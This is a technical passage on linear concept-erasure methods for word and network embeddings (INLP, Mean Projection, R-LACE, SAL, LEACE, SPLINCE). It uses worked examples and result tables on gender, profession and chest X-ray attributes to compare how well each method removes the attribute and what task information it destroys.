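When the attribute is correlated with the task, INLP can remove information that is useful for the task. If most of the nurses in the training data are women, a gender classifier can use features that describe nursing, and INLP then deletes those features along with gender. Averaging over many seeds cancels errors that vary between runs, but not this one, which occurs in every run. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) studied it in theory and in experiments in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*.

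### Why a gender classifier also uses profession

Kumar and colleagues prove in their Lemma 3.1 that a gender classifier can rely on profession even when gender is easy to read from the vectors. The lemma assumes that every coordinate describes either profession or gender, never a mixture, and that the gender coordinates alone let a linear classifier separate men from women without error. The ideal gender classifier would then ignore profession. The lemma also requires profession to separate men from women, but only among the people closest to the ideal classifier's boundary.

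The lemma is about classifiers that maximise the margin, the distance from the boundary to the closest data point. SVMs do this directly when the classes are separable, and logistic classifiers approach the same solution if trained long enough.

The proof tilts the ideal direction slightly towards profession. Let $u$ be the ideal direction and $e$ a direction among the profession coordinates that separates the closest people, both of length one. The tilted direction

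$$\alpha u + \sqrt{1-\alpha^2}\, e$$

also has length one. With $\alpha = 0.99$, it keeps 99% of each person's gender score and adds 14% of the profession score. The closest people lose 1% of their margin but gain from the added term, because profession points the right way for all of them. If the tilt is small enough, the gain always exceeds the loss, since $\sqrt{1-\alpha^2}$ shrinks much more slowly than $1-\alpha$. People farther away may move towards the boundary, but they have room to spare. The tilted classifier therefore has a wider margin than the ideal one, so training will not settle on the ideal one.

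### A fair classifier that becomes unfair

Suppose each vector has two numbers, (profession, gender). The first is positive for nurses and negative for surgeons, and the second is positive for women and negative for men. A profession classifier uses only the sign of the first number, so before the projection, it is fair and classifies everyone in this example correctly.

| Person | Vector | Gender score under (0.6, 0.8) | After projection | Decision afterwards |
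|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female nurse | (1, 3) | 3.0 | (−0.8, 0.6) | Surgeon |
| Male nurse | (1, −3) | −1.8 | (2.08, −1.56) | Nurse |
| Female surgeon | (−1, 3) | 1.8 | (−2.08, 1.56) | Surgeon |
| Male surgeon | (−1, −3) | −3.0 | (0.8, −0.6) | Nurse |
| Female nurse | (0.6, 0.8) | 1.0 | (0, 0) | Undecided |
| Male surgeon | (−0.6, −0.8) | −1.0 | (0, 0) | Undecided |

The ideal gender classifier, (0, 1), has a margin of 0.8. The direction (0.6, 0.8) has a margin of 1, the widest possible, so an SVM learns that direction instead. It differs from (0, 1) only because of the last two people in the table.

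After the projection, the profession classifier makes different decisions for the nurses at (1, 3) and (1, −3), although they differ only in gender. The classifier is the same, but its input has changed, so in terms of the original numbers it now computes 0.64 × profession − 0.48 × gender.

Retraining the last layer helps little here because all six people now lie on one line, and no threshold on it classifies more than four of their professions correctly. Gender also remains readable, because the first two women lie on one side of zero and the first two men on the other.

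Theorem 3.2 in the paper states the general result. If the first gender classifier gives weight to both kinds of coordinates, the projection mixes them, so the new profession coordinates depend on gender and the new gender coordinates depend on profession. If it gives weight only to the profession coordinates, which Kumar and colleagues consider very unlikely, that round removes profession information and leaves gender information intact. As long as each further round finds a new direction, the vectors keep shrinking and may end up at zero.

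According to the theorem, later rounds also cannot reverse the damage, but the proof shows only that no later projection can restore the original vectors. This is true after any projection, including one that removes only gender. In a larger space, later rounds can end the mixing by removing the rest of the gender direction, but this removes another dimension and, with it, more information about profession.

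### Testing INLP on classifiers that ignore the attribute

To test this on real text, Kumar and colleagues trained each task classifier only on examples that shared one value of the attribute, such as tweets by women. The classifier could not learn to use the attribute, so INLP should have left it unchanged. They then froze the network and ran INLP on data containing both values.

| Data | Task | Attribute to remove |
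|---|---|---|
| Synthetic-Text | Does the sentence contain number words? | Length of the sentence |
| MultiNLI | Does one sentence contradict another? | Negation words such as "nobody" |
| Twitter-PAN16 | Does the tweet mention another user? | Author's gender |
| Twitter-AAE | Is the tweet positive or negative? | Author's race |

The experiments varied $\kappa$, the share of examples in which the task label and the attribute agree, from 0.5 (no correlation) upwards. $\kappa$ plays the same role as the ratio in the 2020 tweet experiment. The three real datasets had 10,000 examples each, and the synthetic one had 1,000.

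When the attribute was correlated with the task, however weakly, about twenty rounds of INLP reduced the MultiNLI classifier's accuracy to chance and pushed both Twitter classifiers below 60%. On Synthetic-Text, accuracy fell to 50% at every level of correlation, including zero, and it fell faster when the correlation was stronger.

On the real datasets, the networks' vectors seem to have contained no linear information about the attribute even before INLP was applied. When $\kappa$ was 0.5, a classifier trained to predict the attribute from the original vectors did no better than chance. At higher values of $\kappa$, its accuracy rose in step with $\kappa$ because it could predict the attribute from the task. INLP could therefore remove only information about the task.

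INLP met the 2020 definition of guardedness. If 80% of contradictions contain negation words and 80% of the other pairs do not, the task label alone predicts the attribute with 80% accuracy. Even vectors that encode only the task should therefore give an attribute accuracy near $\kappa$, and running INLP on such data until a linear attribute classifier falls to chance (50%) will remove the task information too.

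Kumar and colleagues trained the attribute classifiers for a single pass over the real datasets, far short of the convergence that the lemma assumes. These experiments therefore support the lemma's conclusion but don't test it under its exact conditions.

Here accuracy dropped after INLP although the classifiers were not using the property. Amnesic probing would wrongly treat that drop as a sign that they were. The control that gives the property's correct labels back could expose the mistake, but less reliably when the correlation is strong. With $\kappa$ = 0.8, a retrained output layer could reach 80% accuracy from those labels alone, which might look like a recovery.

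### Stopping early, and retraining after each round

Ravfogel and colleagues suggested that users could stop when task accuracy begins to drop. Kumar and colleagues found that this can leave a classifier relying on the attribute more than it did at the start. One can check this directly in Synthetic-Text by changing a sentence's length and measuring how much the predicted probability changes. With $\kappa$ at 0.8, accuracy first dropped after about six rounds. By then, because of the mixing shown in the example with nurses and surgeons, changing the length moved the prediction by about 25 percentage points, more than it did in the original classifier.

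Real text rarely permits such edits, so they propose a spuriousness score. It uses the examples that go against the correlation, such as contradictions without negation words. If $\mathrm{Acc}^f$ is the accuracy of classifier $f$ on these examples and $\mathrm{Acc}^*$ that of a classifier known to ignore the attribute, the score is

$$\psi(f) = \left|\,1 - \frac{\mathrm{Acc}^f}{\mathrm{Acc}^*}\right|.$$

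A classifier that gets 60% of these examples right, when the clean classifier gets 80%, has a score of 0.25. On Synthetic-Text with added label noise, the score correlated with the direct measure at 0.83 and 0.95. But the score can be misleading when accuracy drops sharply. A classifier that flips a coin would score 0.375 in the same setting without using the attribute, so the score is hard to interpret for the late rounds of INLP.

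Keeping the task classifier frozen makes INLP look worse than it would in normal use, since Ravfogel and colleagues retrain the last layer. When Kumar and colleagues retrained that layer after every round, accuracy fell less, but still by more than 20% for $\kappa$ above 0.8 on Synthetic-Text, MultiNLI and Twitter-AAE. Stopping early still increased reliance on the attribute. On Synthetic-Text with retraining, accuracy first dropped after about eight rounds, and at that point changing the length moved the prediction by about 10 points.

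Accuracy does not always collapse. In the ten-seed experiment by Han and colleagues, which also used tweets and a ratio of 0.8, INLP lowered accuracy by only about three points.

Adversarial training did not avoid the problem in these tests. It lowered the spuriousness score on MultiNLI, but not to near zero, and did not significantly reduce it on the two Twitter datasets. On Synthetic-Text with label noise, where ordinary training gave a score of zero, adversarial training started from a clean classifier and made it use the attribute, which raised the score.

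### Ways to keep the task out of the attribute classifier

The per-class version of INLP, which trains each round on a single profession, addresses part of the criticism. An SVM trained on the three nurses in the table finds a gender direction of about (−0.10, 0.99), and one trained on the three surgeons finds the same direction. After this direction is projected out, the fair classifier still classifies all six people correctly. Kumar and colleagues tested INLP only with classifiers trained on all examples together, but they used the per-class idea for their own score, training its clean reference attribute classifier on examples with a single task label.

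One could instead balance the data so that each profession has as many women as men. This removes the correlation from the averages, but it does not always correct the direction an SVM finds. If we add a male nurse at (1, −4) and a female surgeon at (−1, 4) to the table, both professions are evenly split, but the SVM still finds (0.6, 0.8) because the two people closest to the boundary have not changed. Balancing by discarding the surplus also leaves only 40% of the examples at $\kappa$ = 0.8, which makes the estimated directions noisier.

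There is little evidence on balanced data. At $\kappa$ = 0.5, the classifiers on the three real datasets stayed above chance, but those datasets had no attribute information for INLP to remove. Synthetic-Text did contain the attribute, and its classifier fell to chance. This may have happened because the late rounds, which largely fit sampling error, removed the axes along which the vectors vary most, probably including the axis for number words.

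*Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2023) trains the attribute classifier and the task classifier together and requires their weight vectors to be orthogonal. In the table, a gender direction of (0.6, 0.8) would force the profession classifier to use (0.8, −0.6), which mislabels the female nurse at (1, 3), so the joint training discourages the tilt. The method temporarily projects out the task direction and repeats the training until no task information is left, so the final attribute direction contains none. It then deletes that direction from the original vectors and looks for the next one, using statistical tests to decide when to stop.

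Holstege and colleagues report that this method separates task from attribute better than existing removal methods on two image datasets and MultiNLI. It assumes that the two kinds of information, or at least enough of each, lie in orthogonal directions. When the task and attribute are correlated, the method does not achieve linear guardedness, because the task features it preserves still predict the attribute.

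SPLINCE hides the attribute while preserving the covariance between the vectors and the task label, but it has a limitation that every method shares.

### Attributes that stay readable within each task class

In November 2026, He and colleagues published the proof, mentioned at the start, that vectors cannot guard a correlated attribute both overall and within each task class unless they lose all linear information about the task. The argument is short. Let $\beta$ be the share of women who are nurses minus the share of men who are. Suppose a linear score averages $g_1$ for nurses and $g_0$ for surgeons, regardless of gender. Then the women's average exceeds the men's by

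$$\beta\,(g_1 - g_0).$$

Guarding gender overall requires this difference to be zero. If $\beta$ is not zero, that is possible only if the score does not distinguish nurses from surgeons or its average depends on gender within a profession.

Suppose 80% of the women and 20% of the men are nurses, the rest are surgeons, and nurses score 1 while surgeons score −1. The women then average 0.6 and the men −0.6. Subtracting 0.6 from every woman's score and adding 0.6 to every man's makes the averages equal, but female nurses now score 0.4 and male nurses 1.6. The mixing example had the same pattern, but a better gender classifier could have prevented it there. Here this pattern follows from the goal of hiding gender overall, so neither SPLINCE nor a perfected INLP could avoid it.

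He and colleagues measured the effect with LEACE, not INLP, on 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The task is to detect a collapsed lung, and the attribute to hide is a chest tube, a sign of past treatment. Of the images with a tube, 88% also show a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without, so $\beta$ is 0.77. They fitted the removal method on some patients, trained attackers to detect the tube on others, and tested on a third group. The table gives AUC values, where 0.5 is chance, for vectors from RAD-DINO, a network trained on chest X-rays.

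| What the classifier predicts | Untouched | LEACE | Task-conditional LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, from the vector alone | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, among images with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| The same, linear attackers only | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

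After LEACE, an attacker can still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis, with an AUC of 0.771. The vectors nevertheless pass two common checks. A linear classifier trained and tested on the fitting data scores exactly 0.5, and an attacker who sees only the vector reaches 0.804, less than the 0.886 possible from the diagnosis alone.

Performance on the task drops mainly for the patients who fit the correlation. In comparisons with images that show neither a collapsed lung nor a tube, the linear classifier's AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.61 for collapsed lungs with a tube, and from 0.89 to 0.81 for those without one.

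He and colleagues derive a formula for this cost. If a linear score separates sick from healthy people by $\Delta$ standard deviations in both groups, and follows a bell curve in each, guarding the attribute lowers the AUC for pairs that follow the correlation from $\Phi(\Delta/\sqrt{2})$ to

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{(1-\beta)\,\Delta}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $\Delta$ = 1.7 and $\beta$ = 0.77, it falls from 0.89 to 0.61. A fuller version lets users estimate the cost before they remove anything. On the X-rays it predicted that pairs of images that differ in both diagnosis and tube status would contribute 0.146 to the drop in AUC, and the measured contribution was 0.128.

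Their remedy, task-conditional LEACE, equalises the attribute groups' averages within each task class instead of overall. It has the same aim as the per-class version of INLP. It removes at most two directions, and the resulting map can be applied to new images without labels. Task-conditional LEACE cut the linear classifier's loss by 76%, from 0.176 to 0.042, while attackers detected the tube within each diagnosis about as well as after ordinary LEACE. The tube is easier to detect from the vector alone than after ordinary LEACE, because the diagnosis stays readable and is correlated with the tube.

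Much of the 0.771 has little to do with the correlation. Linear attackers reached only 0.606, and part of that score came from fitting the method on other patients. When He and colleagues fitted LEACE on the released vectors themselves, linear attackers scored 0.564 among images without a collapsed lung and 0.530 among those with one. Task-conditional LEACE brought both figures to about 0.5. The rest of the 0.771 comes mostly from nonlinear information, which neither method is designed to remove.

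Tests on 85 pairs of attributes in celebrity photographs, such as smiling and high cheekbones, support the same conclusion. After LEACE, attackers who knew the task label still detected the other attribute with average AUCs of 0.860 to 0.900, although most of the pairs were weakly correlated. For the most strongly correlated third of attribute pairs, the task-conditional version avoided about two thirds of the loss on pairs of images that differed in both attributes. Across all 85 attribute pairs, the improvement did not pass the statistical test that He and colleagues set in advance.

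Which version to use depends on the purpose. TPR gaps compare people within the same profession, so a hiring system judged by those gaps needs removal within each profession. Someone who wants to stop others from guessing gender has to hide it overall and accept losing task information. Removal within each class also needs enough examples of every combination of task and attribute. Only 170 of the X-rays showed a tube without a collapsed lung, about 100 of them in each fitting set. On new images in that group, linear attackers detected the tube slightly better after the task-conditional version (AUC 0.651) than after LEACE (0.608).

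## Methods that find the projection without a series of classifiers

For an attribute with two values, the only direction that has to be removed is the difference between the two class averages, which a program can compute in one pass through the data. Most methods proposed since 2022 use this fact. They differ mainly in how they estimate the direction and where they then move the vectors.

### Mean Projection

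Mean Projection (MP), which Haghighatkhah and colleagues introduced in 2022, takes the difference $w = \mu_1 - \mu_0$ between the class averages and projects it out:

$$x' = x - \frac{x \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w.$$

Afterwards the two averages coincide, which linearly guards the attribute on the fitting data.

Male-leaning, female-leaning and neutral words give three averages, and MP removes two differences, neutral minus female and neutral minus male. These differences may not be orthogonal, so projecting them out one after the other could bring back part of the first, as in the failed INLP example with three numbers. A program should instead remove the whole plane they span at once.

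| Classes of GloVe words | Guessing | After MP | After INLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 33.3% | 34.18% | 34.9% (12 rounds) |
| Two | 50% | 50.6% | 50.51% (14 rounds) |

The accuracies are practically the same. With several thousand test words, differences of less than a percentage point could be chance. But MP removed two directions in the first row and one in the second, while 12 INLP rounds with three classes can remove up to 36.

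The results on biographies are more mixed. Haghighatkhah and colleagues followed the 2020 experiments in treating each profession separately, so they computed one difference between women and men for each of the 28 professions. MP can then remove up to 28 directions, which is more than the single projection in the paper's title but far fewer than INLP's 100 to 300 rounds.

| Representation | Profession accuracy, INLP and MP | TPR gap, INLP and MP |
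|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 77.1% and 76.7% | 0.111 and 0.001 |
| FastText | 73.6% and 75.6% | 0.103 and 0.092 |
| BERT | 74.7% and 75.2% | 0.065 and 0.083 |

MP did slightly better on FastText vectors. On BERT, INLP reduced the gap by 64.3% and MP by 52.2%. MP's gap of 0.001 for word counts is implausibly small. Even a classifier that treated men and women alike would show a root-mean-square gap of about 0.014 by chance on a test set of 98,000 biographies. Perhaps the figure is an average in which gaps in favour of men cancel gaps in favour of women. Without that figure, neither method is clearly better on fairness in the biographies.

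### Outliers and the Tukey median

A few extreme vectors can shift an average a lot. Suppose nine women are at (1, 0), a tenth is at (1, 20), and all ten men are at (−1, 0). The women's average is (1, 2) and the men's is (−1, 0), so MP removes the direction (2, 2). What remains of each vector is the first number minus the second, which is 1 for nine of the women, −19 for the tenth and −1 for every man. Both groups now average −1, but the rule "woman if above zero" is still right for 19 of the 20 people. A classifier trained with the logistic loss would not find that rule, but someone who searched for the most accurate threshold would.

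Haghighatkhah and colleagues propose a second method for such cases, the Tukey Median Projection, which replaces the averages with medians. To find the Tukey depth of a point, one draws every line through it (in more dimensions, every hyperplane) and counts the data points on each side, including those on the line. The smallest count is the depth, and the deepest point is the Tukey median. In the example, the women's median is (1, 0), since the outlier hardly affects it, and the men's is (−1, 0). The method removes the direction between them, (1, 0). Only the tenth woman can then be distinguished from the rest, and the best rule classifies 11 of the 20 correctly.

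Unlike MP, the method guarantees that every linear classifier makes at least as many mistakes after the projection as the smaller of the two medians' depths. A class of $n$ points in $d$ dimensions always has a median of depth at least $n/(d+1)$. For some datasets, no single projection can force more than roughly $n/d$ mistakes, so in the worst case the method is within a constant factor of the best possible.

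However, with 7,500 words per class and 300 dimensions, the guarantee is only 25 mistakes among 15,000 words, so a classifier could still reach 99.8% accuracy. Results on real data should be much better, but exact Tukey medians take too long to compute in so many dimensions. For fast approximations, the guarantee falls to the order of $n/d^2$, which is less than one mistake here. Haghighatkhah and colleagues tested only MP and recommend it for practical use.

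### A game between a projection and a classifier

In *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel and colleagues look directly for the projection that hurts the best classifier most. Let $\mathcal{P}_k$ be the set of orthogonal projections that remove $k$ directions, $\theta$ the classifier's weights and $\ell$ its loss. The problem is

$$\min_{\theta}\; \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}_k}\; \sum_{i} \ell(z_i,\; \theta \cdot P x_i).$$

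Training alternates between a gradient step that improves the classifier and one that changes the projection $P$ to make the classifier worse.

Optimizing over orthogonal projections is difficult because they do not form a convex set. The midpoint of two projections is usually not a projection. Every eigenvalue of an orthogonal projection is 0 or 1. The method, R-LACE (R for "relaxed"), also allows eigenvalues in between, as long as their sum stays the same. This larger set, the Fantope, is convex. After each step, the program moves $P$ to the nearest matrix in the Fantope, and at the end it rounds the eigenvalues to 0 or 1. In a test on GloVe vectors with $k = 6$, the eigenvalues were already close to 0 or 1 before rounding.

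R-LACE starts both players from random values and trains on random batches of examples. Alternating between the players can also make them circle around the solution, and Ravfogel and colleagues saw that the loss did not settle smoothly. They ran 50,000 steps on the word vectors, and at regular intervals they froze the projection and trained a fresh classifier against it. They kept the projection that gave the highest loss, and a different seed can change which checkpoint that is.

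In practice, R-LACE runs with $k = 1$ barely differed. Over five runs, the association of gendered names with mathematics and art was 0.80 ± 0.01 after R-LACE and 1.10 ± 0.10 after one round of INLP. For professions and family, the scores were 0.78 ± 0.01 and 1.15 ± 0.07. Later theory suggests why R-LACE varied so little. When an attribute has two values and the classifier may use an offset, the optimal projection equalises the two groups' averages. If it can remove only one direction, that direction must be $\delta$, the difference between the averages. R-LACE's 50,000 steps with $k = 1$ therefore approximate the projection that MP computes exactly.

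This reason for stability no longer holds when $k$ is larger than 1, because any subspace that contains $\delta$ is then an equally good solution. With $k = 100$, the game leaves 99 directions undetermined, and they depend on the starting values and the path of training. R-LACE is therefore best run with $k = 1$ on a two-valued attribute.

On BERT's vectors for biographies, removing one direction with R-LACE lowered gender accuracy from 99.32% to 52.48%, while removing the first INLP direction lowered it only to 98.98%. After 100 directions, INLP had lowered gender accuracy to 53.21%, but profession accuracy had fallen from 79.14% to 71.94%. With R-LACE, profession accuracy fell only to 78.86%. INLP ended with a slightly smaller TPR gap, 0.099 against 0.109. When Ravfogel and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on the professions before applying either method, neither changed the gap by more than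 the spread between runs, which was about 0.01 and included variation from retraining BERT each time.

"Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure" also tests R-LACE on the pixels of small face photographs. To hide whether a person wore glasses, the projection drew something like sunglasses on every face. This works because guarding an attribute only requires that a linear classifier cannot distinguish the groups, whether everyone ends up with glasses or nobody does.

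### Spectral removal

Shao and colleagues' spectral attribute removal (SAL) uses covariance to find nearly the same projection as MP. It computes the matrix of covariances between the coordinates of the vectors and the labels. A singular value decomposition of this matrix gives the directions in which the vectors and labels covary, strongest first, and SAL projects out the top few.

For a two-valued label, the covariance is a multiple of $\delta$, so SAL and MP remove the same direction, as Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) note. With more classes, the column of the covariance matrix for class $j$ is $P(Z=j)(\mu_j - \mu)$, where $\mu$ is the overall average. Removing every direction with non-zero covariance makes all the class averages equal, while removing fewer leaves the weakest differences in place. Neither method involves random choices once the data are fixed.

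### LEACE: the same direction, with a smaller change

MP projects the vectors orthogonally onto the plane perpendicular to $\delta$. Guarding the attribute only requires sending $\delta$ to zero, so the vectors do not have to land in that plane. *LEACE* (least-squares concept erasure) uses this freedom to change the vectors as little as possible on average.

The calculation has three steps. The first is whitening, a linear map $W = \Sigma^{-1/2}$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the vectors. It stretches and rotates the data until they have variance 1 in every direction and no correlations. The second step is an orthogonal projection that removes the directions in which the whitened data covary with the attribute. The third undoes the whitening. Written as one formula,

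$$r(x) = x - W^{+}\, P_{W\Sigma_{XZ}}\, W\,(x - \mu),$$

where $\Sigma_{XZ}$ is the matrix of covariances between vectors and labels, $P_{W\Sigma_{XZ}}$ the orthogonal projection onto the span of its whitened columns, and $W^{+}$ the (pseudo)inverse of $W$.

For two classes the matrices collapse into something easier to read. Let $w = \Sigma^{-1}\delta$. Then

$$r(x) = x - \frac{w \cdot (x - \mu)}{w \cdot \delta}\;\delta.$$

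The vector $w$ points in the direction of the best linear classifier from the Gaussian example, which is the direction an ideal first round of INLP would delete. LEACE uses $w$ only to measure how far each vector should move, then moves the vector along $\delta$.

In that example, $\delta = (1, 0)$ and $w$ is proportional to $(1, -0.8)$. If the overall average is zero, the methods treat the vector (2, 1) as follows.

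| Method | (2, 1) moves to | Average squared change over all vectors | Share of the difference in averages left |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, one round | (1.27, 1.59) | 0.37 | 62% |
| Mean Projection | (0, 1) | 1.25 | 0% |
| LEACE | (0.8, 1) | 0.61 | 0% |

MP deletes the first number. LEACE replaces it with 0.8 times the second number, which is the best linear guess of the first, and this halves the damage.

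A short argument shows that no linear map with a constant added can do better. Let $D = x - r(x)$ be the change, and let $c = \mathrm{Cov}(X,Z)$. If $r(x)$ is to have no covariance with $Z$, the change has to carry all of it, so along any direction $u$ we need $\mathrm{Cov}(u \cdot D, Z) = u \cdot c$. Now let $\hat z$ be the least-squares prediction of $Z$ from $X$. Whatever $\hat z$ misses is uncorrelated with every linear function of $X$, including $u \cdot D$, so we may put $\hat z$ in place of $Z$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

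$$\mathrm{Var}(u \cdot D) \ge \frac{(u \cdot c)^2}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat z)},$$

with equality when $u \cdot D$ is a multiple of $\hat z$. LEACE moves every vector by a multiple of $\hat z$ along $c$, and thus reaches the minimum in all directions at once. This is why it is optimal for every way of weighting the directions, and not just for ordinary distance. The proof in *LEACE* covers any number of classes, and also numeric attributes if the attacker uses least-squares regression.

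### How LEACE compares with INLP

*LEACE* compares its method with INLP on BERT. To remove information about 18 parts of speech, 20 rounds of INLP lowered the rank of the vectors by 360, while LEACE lowered it by 17. After INLP, a classifier could still do better than guessing. Removing part of speech with INLP hurt BERT's word predictions most at layer 6, but removing it with LEACE hurt them most at layer 11 and had little effect before layer 8. The LEACE result deserves more trust, because INLP removed so many dimensions that it is hard to say what caused the damage.

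On the biographies, LEACE reduced the RMS gap from 0.198 to 0.084, while profession accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. These figures seem to come from a profession classifier trained before the erasure. A new classifier fitted to the erased vectors had an accuracy of 78.1% but a gap of 0.158. Most of the improvement in fairness therefore depended on not retraining the last layer, whereas Ravfogel and colleagues recommend retraining it after INLP. A team that plans to retrain should expect a gap closer to 0.158.

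The choice of the plane the projection lands on matters most when the rest of the network stays frozen. *LEACE* includes an experiment that erased part-of-speech information before every layer of several language models, one layer after another. The measure was the number of bits each model needed to predict each byte of text, so lower is better.

| Model | Untouched | Random directions | LEACE | SAL |
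|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 |

After SAL was applied, the LLaMA models did worse than a table of word frequencies, which needs 2.90 bits. SAL and LEACE both remove the covariance with part of speech, but SAL ignores the correlations between coordinates and does not correct for the overall average. Judged by SAL alone, the models would seem to depend on part of speech far more than the LEACE figures suggest.

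### SPLINCE: keeping the task as well

LEACE makes the smallest change overall, but that change can still fall on information the task needs. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters add a second condition. Their method, which they first named SPLICE and renamed SPLINCE for publication, must remove the covariance with the attribute $z$ and keep the covariance with the task label $y$ exactly as it was:

$$P\,\Sigma_{xz} = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad P\,\Sigma_{xy} = \Sigma_{xy}.$$

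SPLINCE changes the vectors less than any other linear map that meets both conditions. Like LEACE, it whitens the vectors, projects them and undoes the whitening, but its projection is oblique instead of orthogonal.

For a two-valued attribute and task, such as gender and profession, LEACE and SPLINCE both move vectors along the same direction $\delta$, but they use different scores to set how far. LEACE uses a score that predicts gender as well as possible, and if most nurses are women, that score partly measures nursing. SPLINCE uses a score that covaries with gender but has no covariance with profession.

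Suppose each vector has two uncorrelated numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, with mean 0 and variance 1. Gender, coded as 1 and −1, has a covariance of 0.3 with $x_1$ and 0.4 with $x_2$. Profession has a covariance of 0.5 with $x_1$ and 0 with $x_2$. LEACE changes the first number to $0.64x_1 - 0.48x_2$, which reduces its covariance with profession to 0.32. SPLINCE changes it to $x_1 - 0.75x_2$, which keeps the full 0.5 and has a covariance with gender of $0.3 - 0.75 \times 0.4 = 0$. However, SPLINCE changes the vectors more, with an average squared change of 1.56 compared with 1 for LEACE. As in the conflict described in the previous section, a frozen profession classifier that reads the first number keeps its signal but now also responds to $x_2$, which is uncorrelated with profession.

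The two conditions are also incompatible if the task and the attribute covary with the vectors along the same direction, because a map cannot both delete and preserve that direction.

Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters report better results with SPLINCE than with LEACE and SAL on *Bias in Bios* in a strongly imbalanced setting, where they retrained the last layer with a penalty on large weights. They report the same for Winobias, which tests whether a language model links pronouns to occupations by stereotype. In that test they kept the network frozen, and SPLINCE removed stereotypes while keeping facts that correlate with gender.

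Those are the two situations in which SPLINCE can help. The earlier theorem about oblique projections implies that SPLINCE, LEACE and SAL give identical predictions if someone retrains the last layer without a penalty. He and colleagues confirmed this on chest X-rays, where SPLINCE and LEACE differed by at most 0.009 in AUC for retrained linear classifiers.

### What still varies from sample to sample

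On fixed data, the methods differ in how much they leave to chance.

| Method | What it removes | What can differ between runs on the same data |
|---|---|---|
| INLP | Weights of successive classifiers | Shuffling, starting weights, order of task classes, stopping |
| R-LACE | The subspace found by the game | Starting values, batches, choice of checkpoint |
| MP, SAL | Differences between class averages | Nothing |
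| LEACE | The same, with a smaller change | Nothing |
| SPLINCE | The same, keeping the task covariance | Nothing |

The closed-form methods have no seed variance, so running MP on the same data with ten seeds gives the same projection every time. They still have sampling variance, because every formula in this section uses averages or covariances estimated from a sample, and a different sample gives a different projection.

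Sampling error does less harm in closed-form methods than in INLP. A closed-form method estimates only the original difference between the averages, which is usually large. INLP also looks for directions in the small differences that remain, where two samples can give almost completely different results.

If a method removes an estimate $\delta + e$ instead of the true $\delta$, a small difference between the groups remains in new data, and its length is close to that of the error $e$. He and colleagues show that when the signal is strong, the squared length of this remainder in whitened data is proportional to $d/n$, the number of dimensions divided by the number of examples, and hardly depends on the signal's strength. Halving the length therefore takes four times as much data. For 300 dimensions and 5,250 words per class, the length is about 0.34 standard deviations. An attacker could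 then reach about 57% accuracy with unlimited new examples, or about 55% with a fresh sample of the same size.

A classifier retrained on the fitting data cannot detect any of this, because there the averages coincide exactly. That may flatter MP's 50.6% in the test on GloVe words, if the new classifier trained on the words that had supplied the averages. In He and colleagues' experiments on celebrity photographs, a linear classifier trained and tested on the fitting data had an AUC of exactly 0.5 for every attribute, as on the X-rays, but linear attackers reached average AUCs of 0.538 to 0.554 on new people, depending on the image network. (Neural networks reached 0.863 to 0.903, since a closed form does nothing more than INLP about nonlinear information.)

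LEACE and SPLINCE also have to estimate the full covariance matrix, which is a problem when examples are scarce. The persona experiments had far fewer prompts than numbers per vector, so the prediction $\hat z$ could match the labels of the fitting examples perfectly and still be mostly noise for a new prompt. LEACE would then move new vectors by unreliable amounts. MP needs only the averages, so it may be safer in such cases, even though its average change on well-estimated data is larger.

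A study that uses a closed form should therefore report its spread over resampled data, for instance by refitting the projection on random halves.

### When INLP may still be the better choice

MP and LEACE find a single direction for a two-valued attribute, and after removing it there is no second one. R-LACE can return several directions, but as a subspace with no order. INLP produces a list of directions ordered roughly from most to least predictive, which some research needs. Malik and ElSherief used such a list to strengthen or weaken a persona step by step. Researchers can also use the list to measure how redundantly a model encodes an attribute, meaning how many mutually orthogonal classifiers can predict it. After INLP removed the first direction from BERT's vectors for biographies, a second classifier, orthogonal to the first, still predicted gender with 98.98% accuracy, almost as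 well as the first.

R-LACE nevertheless hid gender by removing one direction, so the directions in the list are not separate components of gender. If the attribute has many classes, SAL also gives an ordered list. It ranks directions by the strength of their covariance with the attribute and uses no random seed, but the list always has fewer directions than there are classes.

INLP had the smaller TPR gap on BERT's vectors in two of the per-profession comparisons above, by 0.018 against MP and by 0.010 against R-LACE. Neither comparison includes the spread between runs for those figures, and in the R-LACE comparison INLP's smaller gap came with a loss of about seven points of profession accuracy. A team that cares mostly about the gap could reasonably try both INLP and MP on several samples of its own data and keep whichever does better on people whose data wasn't used to fit either method.
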